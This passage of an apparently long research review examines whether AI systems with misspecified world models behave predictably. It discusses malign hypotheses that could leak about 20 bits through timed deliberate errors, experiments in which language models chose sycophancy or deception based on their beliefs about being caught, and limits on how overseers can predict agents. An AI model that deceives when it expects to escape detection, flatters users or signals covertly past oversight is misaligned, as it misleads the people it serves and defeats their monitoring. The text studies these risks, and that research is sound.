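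If the surviving model is 2/3, the imitator picks heads two thirds of the time forever. Over the next 10,000 rounds, it is almost certain to pick heads more than 60% of the time, which the demonstrator would do with a probability below $10^{-88}$. So without a true model, the imitator can be almost certain to do something the demonstrator would almost never do. This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues' conjecture, because the closest model also predicts the event, but it shows that the conjecture can offer little protection when that model is a poor one.

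### Demski and Cohen on real learners

Abram Demski and Michael Cohen argued about the imitator in the comments under Demski's post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Both were concerned with malign hypotheses, which are programs that predict well until a false prediction would serve their own goals. The imitator is meant to be safe as long as it keeps at least one accurate and harmless model among those it considers plausible.

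Demski objected that without realizability, there may be no single best model that stays in the set. He imagined learning to imitate a woman called Sally, who has unrelated opinions about flowers, butter and much else. Each leading model has predicted some of these correctly. If butter suddenly becomes important in her life, a harmless model that had predicted only her opinions about flowers correctly could fall far behind, leaving only malign models in the set.

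Cohen replied that a malign model's knowledge of butter should also be available to a harmless model, and that an intelligent learner could combine what two models know. He also pointed out that real learners run for a finite time. The harmless model that is best at the end can't have had a vanishingly small weight earlier, because it would have struggled to recover. A designer can therefore choose an $\alpha$ small enough to include it. But he granted that the rankings could oscillate forever if the run is infinite and the class of models is finite and lacks the truth.

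The coin example suggests how small $\alpha$ might have to be. Suppose a learner sees every flip of a fair coin and again has only the models 1/3 and 2/3. In about half of all runs of 20,000 flips, the model that leads at the end had a weight below $10^{-14}$ at some point. If one of the two models were true, the chance of its weight ever falling that low would be at most $2\times10^{-14}$. Cohen's argument still works with a smaller $\alpha$, but this means more questions, and the value needed depends on the length of the run and on how closely the models are tied.

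They also disagreed about neural networks. Training normally produces one network, so Demski thought a designer would need many separate training runs, which might all produce similar models with the same flaw. Cohen accepted that getting diverse models out of a neural network could be hard, but considered it a clear problem worth working on. Demski said people he knew had thought hard about the method and concluded it was fruitless.

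Demski's main worry was that a malign model could influence people by choosing when to trigger a question. Cohen answered that a model loses its place after one deliberate error, so it could send only about 20 bits, which he didn't think was dangerous. The exchange ended without agreement. They differed less on realizability than it might seem, because Cohen said he had worked in a setting without the problem and didn't claim to have solved it.

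### Testing whether any model fits

To find out whether all its models are wrong, an agent has to compare their predictions with the data. Statisticians often use a posterior predictive check:

1. Choose a feature of the data, such as the number of heads.
2. Pick a model at random according to the posterior, use it to simulate a data set of the same size, and repeat this many times.
3. Count how often the simulated feature is at least as extreme as the real one.

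If this almost never happens, the models fit badly, however confident the agent is in one of them. An agent that is almost certain the probability of heads is 2/3 expects about 6,667 heads in 10,000 flips, with a standard deviation of 47. The actual number, about 5,000, is about 35 standard deviations lower. Even after 72 flips, the number of heads would typically be three standard deviations from what the agent expects. Lanzani's agent uses this kind of misfit directly in its decisions.

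Andreea Bobu and colleagues applied this idea to robots in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away from her laptop, but the robot has hypotheses only about how high and how upright she wants it to hold a cup. An ordinary learner would treat the push as evidence about height or tilt. Bobu's robot also estimates how well its hypotheses explain the push. If the push would be an odd way to achieve any of the goals the robot can represent, it learns very little from the push.

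Bobu and colleagues tested the method on recorded human corrections and then in a study where people physically corrected a robot arm with seven joints. The method made the robot less likely to learn preferences that people hadn't meant to express. They later extended it to demonstrations. But a robot that discounts a push may carry on with its old plan. If the person was trying to stop it, the robot should have treated the misfit as a reason to pause and ask.

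### What a misfit test can't detect

Testing a model's predictions about rare events takes a long time. Suppose the true accident rate is one in 10,000 and the agent's model puts it at one in 100,000. Over 10,000 observations, the model predicts an average of 0.1 accidents. A check that allows one false alarm in a thousand would reject the model only if there were at least three accidents, which has an 8% chance of happening. Over 100,000 observations, the check would have a 93% chance of detecting the error, but by then there would have been ten accidents on average.

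An agent that selects its own data may never collect the data that would show that none of its models fits. The manager who underrated her team is one example. The coin-tossing imitator is another, because once it stops asking, it no longer sees what the demonstrator would do. A designer could make it ask in one round in a thousand, chosen at random whether or not its models disagree, and test those answers separately. Collecting 72 answers would take about 72,000 rounds. Asking a demonstrator at random is fairly safe because she chooses the action, whereas random experiments by the agent could lead it into a trap.

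One-off decisions are the hardest case. If an agent has never taken an action or been shown its result, its models can fit all the past data and still be wrong about that action. A misfit test won't detect this error, and if the models also agree, the agent has no reason to ask. The pessimistic agent has some protection because it avoids unprecedented events even when its best models predict no harm, but only if its class includes a model that predicts disaster from the event.

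## Checking the claim against trained AI systems

All these designs start from an explicit set of models, each with a weight. A trained neural network has no such set. It consists of many numbers, also called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Nobody can tell from these numbers which hypotheses the network represents or how much probability it assigns to each, so the theorems apply to it only by analogy.

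### What would have to be measured

The network's closest equivalent to a model class is the set of functions it could compute under some setting of its weights. Training reaches only part of this set, and the starting weights and training method make some functions easier to reach than others, which works a little like a prior. But training ends with one setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian agent would have a posterior over many.

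A language model also adapts to the text in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some interpret it as implicit Bayesian inference. On that view, the model class is the set of hypotheses the trained network can distinguish between using its prompt, which is quite different from the model class during training.

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth suggests that the analogy to AIXI is closest before reinforcement learning, when a network is nearly a black-box predictor and anyone can read its probabilities. Reinforcement learning produces a policy that doesn't expose any explicit planning. In a comment on the post, he adds that statements about AIXI will, at best, hold only asymptotically for real systems.

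Learning theorists divide a trained system's error into three parts. Approximation error remains even with the best possible weights, estimation error comes from finite data, and optimisation error comes from training that stops short of the best weights. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that together these guarantee a systematic deviation from the intended objective, however well the designers specify it. Their argument doesn't establish how large the deviation is, and it could be as small as giving a fair coin a 0.501 chance of heads. Only approximation error corresponds to an unrealizable problem, and counting wrong answers can't separate it from the other two.

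To separate them, a researcher would need a task whose true rule she knows, and would need to measure how much error remains as data and training time grow. To apply the Berk–Nash results, she would also need the system's predictions for actions it doesn't take. She could repeat the training to see whether small differences at the start change the final behaviour, and let the system keep learning for a long time to see whether its behaviour settles. Each study below covers only a small part of this.

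### Whether a system fails the same way twice

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different attempts. They gave a fixed model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

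Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 30%. Its average squared error is 0.60, of which 0.18 is squared bias and 0.42 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore 70%.

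Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs that unit tests could check, and questions about an AI system's attitudes to risk and safety. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions, changing the random seed each time. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt each time.

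Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half was still considerably more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that, for many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The pattern might then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

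The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a critique titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent ones in the hardest group.

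One experiment did have a known true rule. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. RobertM objects that the smaller networks' bias came from lack of ability and has little to do with pursuing a wrong goal.

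Hägele and colleagues concluded from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure supports this conclusion only weakly. If the model in the example improves until it is wrong in 5% of runs, its error-incoherence rises to 95%, because the remaining errors are rare and irregular. RobertM makes the same point with a system whose bias and variance are both tiny. It would count as highly incoherent, but that wouldn't show that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Another critic argues in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

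A member of the research team replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had well-specified objectives. They worry that if developers train a system on a poor objective, the resulting bias will come to dominate as the system improves.

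These data bear on Wyeth's claim mainly because a model that answers correctly in 70% of runs can evidently produce the right answer. Its failures in the other 30% therefore don't show that the truth lies outside what it can represent, but they do make a single run hard to forecast. An overseer who has tried a task 30 times knows roughly how often the system fails, but not whether the next attempt will fail. Similarly, an observer could forecast how often the endlessly switching agent would take each action, but not when.

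Averaging several answers makes the outcome more predictable. In a test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.42 to 0.042 and the error-incoherence to 19%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

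### Beliefs supplied by a prompt

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the Berk–Nash account of acting under false models. They ran two repeated games with six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. After each round, they added the action and its result to the prompt, which kept only the ten most recent rounds. The weights never changed, so all the learning was in-context.

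In the first game, a user made a factual mistake and the model either agreed or corrected it. Agreeing earned a reward with probability $p_S$, and correcting the mistake earned one with probability $p_H$. Xu and colleagues varied both probabilities over a ten-by-ten grid and ran each combination for 50 rounds with ten random seeds. Their theory assumes that the agent confuses approval with accuracy, and predicts that its behaviour changes wherever either probability crosses one half.

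The results broadly matched the four patterns that Dai and colleagues derived for an agent with two models and two actions. The trained models were reliably honest when $p_H$ was above one half and $p_S$ below it, and mostly sycophantic in the opposite case. The same model could settle on either answer when both rewards were likely, but kept switching between them when both were unlikely.

A much simpler rule would also produce some of this behavior. Suppose a player repeats any answer that earned a reward and changes it after any failure. She switches in 80% of rounds if both answers succeed 20% of the time, and in 20% of rounds if both succeed 80% of the time. She has no model of the world, so frequent switching alone is poor evidence that a learner has a false one. When honesty succeeds 80% of the time and agreement 20%, she would still agree with the user in a fifth of rounds. The language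 models' median rate in that part of the grid was near zero, so they were evidently doing more than following her rule. But a learner with a good model class might also keep switching if it could remember only ten rounds.

The second game offered a choice between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if the model was caught. Deception is the better bet only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. Xu and colleagues set the true chance at 11 values from 0 to 1, and used system prompts to give the model one of three ranges of belief about it:

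| Belief about the chance of being caught | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| at most 0.1 | deceived almost every time, even when the true chance approached 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | deceived some of the time, less often as the true chance rose, and often still did above 0.45 |
| at least 0.9 | almost never deceived, even when the true chance was 0 |

Unexpectedly, given Wyeth's inference, the hardest model to predict was the one given the range from 0.1 to 0.6, which contained the true chance at six of the 11 settings. Models given the extreme ranges, which excluded the true chance at nearly every setting, were very easy to predict. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' theorem, which shows that when deception is the worse bet, the behaviours that can persist depend on where the agent's range of beliefs lies relative to 0.45, and not on whether that range contains the truth.

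The proposed remedy, subjective model engineering, exploits this. A designer would restrict what a system can believe, so that no belief it can hold makes a dangerous action look worthwhile. One suggestion is a separate risk-assessment module that cannot report a probability below a fixed minimum. The designer would deliberately misspecify the agent's model class to make its behaviour predictable.

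However, this protection depends on the size of the reward for deception. If the reward for successful deception were 2,000 instead of 100, then for a model that estimated a 90% chance of being caught, the expected reward would be 110 for deceiving and 10 for honesty. A designer would therefore need to know the most a system could gain from a dangerous action.

The experiment is also weak evidence about beliefs that arise in training. If a model told that the risk is at most 10% keeps deceiving after ten failures in a row, it may be unable to form a more pessimistic belief, or it may be following its instructions. Asking the model how likely it now thinks it is to be caught would help distinguish these explanations.

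### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

An overseer usually has to judge a system by its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much she can infer from this under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, chooses whatever action that model rates best, and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where she observes it. The overseer also sees those effects and wants to predict what the agent will do after a specified change to the environment. They call the agent weakly predictable if she can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

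Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. For the two in five patients with high blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors now want to use the system for people taking a second drug that always causes high blood pressure.

Nobody has observed how the other three in five patients would respond if they had high blood pressure. Treatment 1 might therefore work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of the new group, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Treatment 1 could be up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0, or up to 40 points worse. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the observations equally well but imply opposite treatment choices, so the overseer can't rule out either choice.

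More relevant data would help. By their formula, if the treatments worked at the same rates among patients with high blood pressure, she could rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of the observed patients had the condition. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour rules out any action if the agent knows only that something about the environment has changed, not what.

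Even if the agent's model were exactly right about everything it has encountered, the overseer would still be uncertain, because the overseer doesn't know how the agent fills the gaps in its experience. Bellot and colleagues also estimated how much the worst cases deteriorate if the agent's beliefs about the original environment can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance. The worst case for treatment 1 moved from −40 to −55 points, and for treatment 0 from −80 to −88. In this example, at least, a modest error in the agent's model adds less to the overseer's uncertainty than the missing data do.

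A system may also pursue something other than the outcome she measures. Suppose at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by her measure are also good by the system's own standard. The guaranteed limits are then −64 and −82 points. If she knows of no link between the two standards, she can't infer anything about the system's choice from its past behaviour.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs tended to approach a constant. This constant was often close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. This pattern is more regular than the confident, arbitrary answers that neural networks have a reputation for giving to unfamiliar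 inputs.

The experiments tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three ways of scoring errors and two kinds of network. The test data differed from the training data in ways that ranged from added noise to sketches in place of photographs. A second, simpler model measured how unfamiliar each test set was by learning to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the first network's outputs came to the constant.

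Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed terms that a network adds at each layer dominate its output. They observed this in trained image classifiers and proved related results for a simplified type of network.

A designer can use the effect to make a system cautious. In one test, a network had to predict the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming the same class regardless of the input earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the constant prediction declines to answer.

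These networks had no accurate model of the unfamiliar inputs, but an observer could often predict roughly what they would do. The same regularity would be dangerous where the best constant answer is to carry on, such as holding the wheel still for a network trained to steer on straight motorways. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and they cannot fully explain when the pattern holds. Their networks gave one output per input. Hägele and colleagues later studied language models whose answers build on many earlier steps, and found that the errors became less consistent as the answers grew longer.

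### Whether greater capability helps

In his March 2026 comments, Wyeth gives a reason to expect the problem to shrink as systems improve. He thinks neural networks are a worry only because they generalise well, and that to the extent they do, they should generalise asymptotically something like AIXI. He considers a system that pursues its reward until some date and then switches to another goal. If a network could acquire such an arbitrary quirk in its goals, he asks, why wouldn't similar quirks ruin its abilities on the same date? This argument has made him less worried about that kind of failure, though he says he doesn't know whether good generalisation is enough.

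The argument is stronger for beliefs than for goals. A system that predicts the laws of physics will change next January will start to fail in January, whatever its goal. But a system can remain fully competent if its goal differs from its reward only in situations that training never covered, and the goal it learned may be no more complicated than the intended one. Wyeth himself doubts that results about AIXI can ensure the right values in a real system, because they would carry over only up to constant factors, and an error of that size could make the values wrong.

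*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues for the opposite conclusion. It accepts that intelligent agents need good models of their environment and that these models improve with intelligence, but adds that a more capable agent also pursues its goal more effectively. The essay cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), who showed that, under plausible assumptions, optimising a goal hard enough can do net harm if the goal leaves out some of what people value. Developers would therefore have to specify the goal more precisely for a more capable system. The essay offers no data on how quickly the required precision grows.

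Capable systems may also change the world they were trained to predict. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that deploying AI changes its environment, so data from before deployment no longer match the conditions it acts in. For example, a system that was almost exactly right about last year's market could be wrong about the market once many copies of it are trading there.

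Wyeth's argument is about how large a system's errors are, and the essay's is about how much damage they do. They can both be right, because the harm depends on both factors. If a new system's errors are a tenth as large but it works where an error of a given size does a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm rises tenfold.

The experiments mostly measure the first quantity, and those measurements favour Wyeth's side. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, with the fastest improvement on the hardest questions. The proof that sufficiently general agents contain a model of their world also supports him, and Bellot and colleagues list a similar result for agents that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes. But their medical system also had an accurate model of its training environment, and an overseer still couldn't tell which treatment it would choose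 for the new patients.

These studies don't show whether the damage per error grows faster than the errors shrink. A wrong exam answer does the same damage whichever model gives it. Hägele and colleagues also did their research in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't cover newer systems. Researchers could test this better by giving systems of increasing ability the same simulated job, letting the abler ones take larger and less reversible actions, as they would in practice, and comparing the total damage instead of the error rate.
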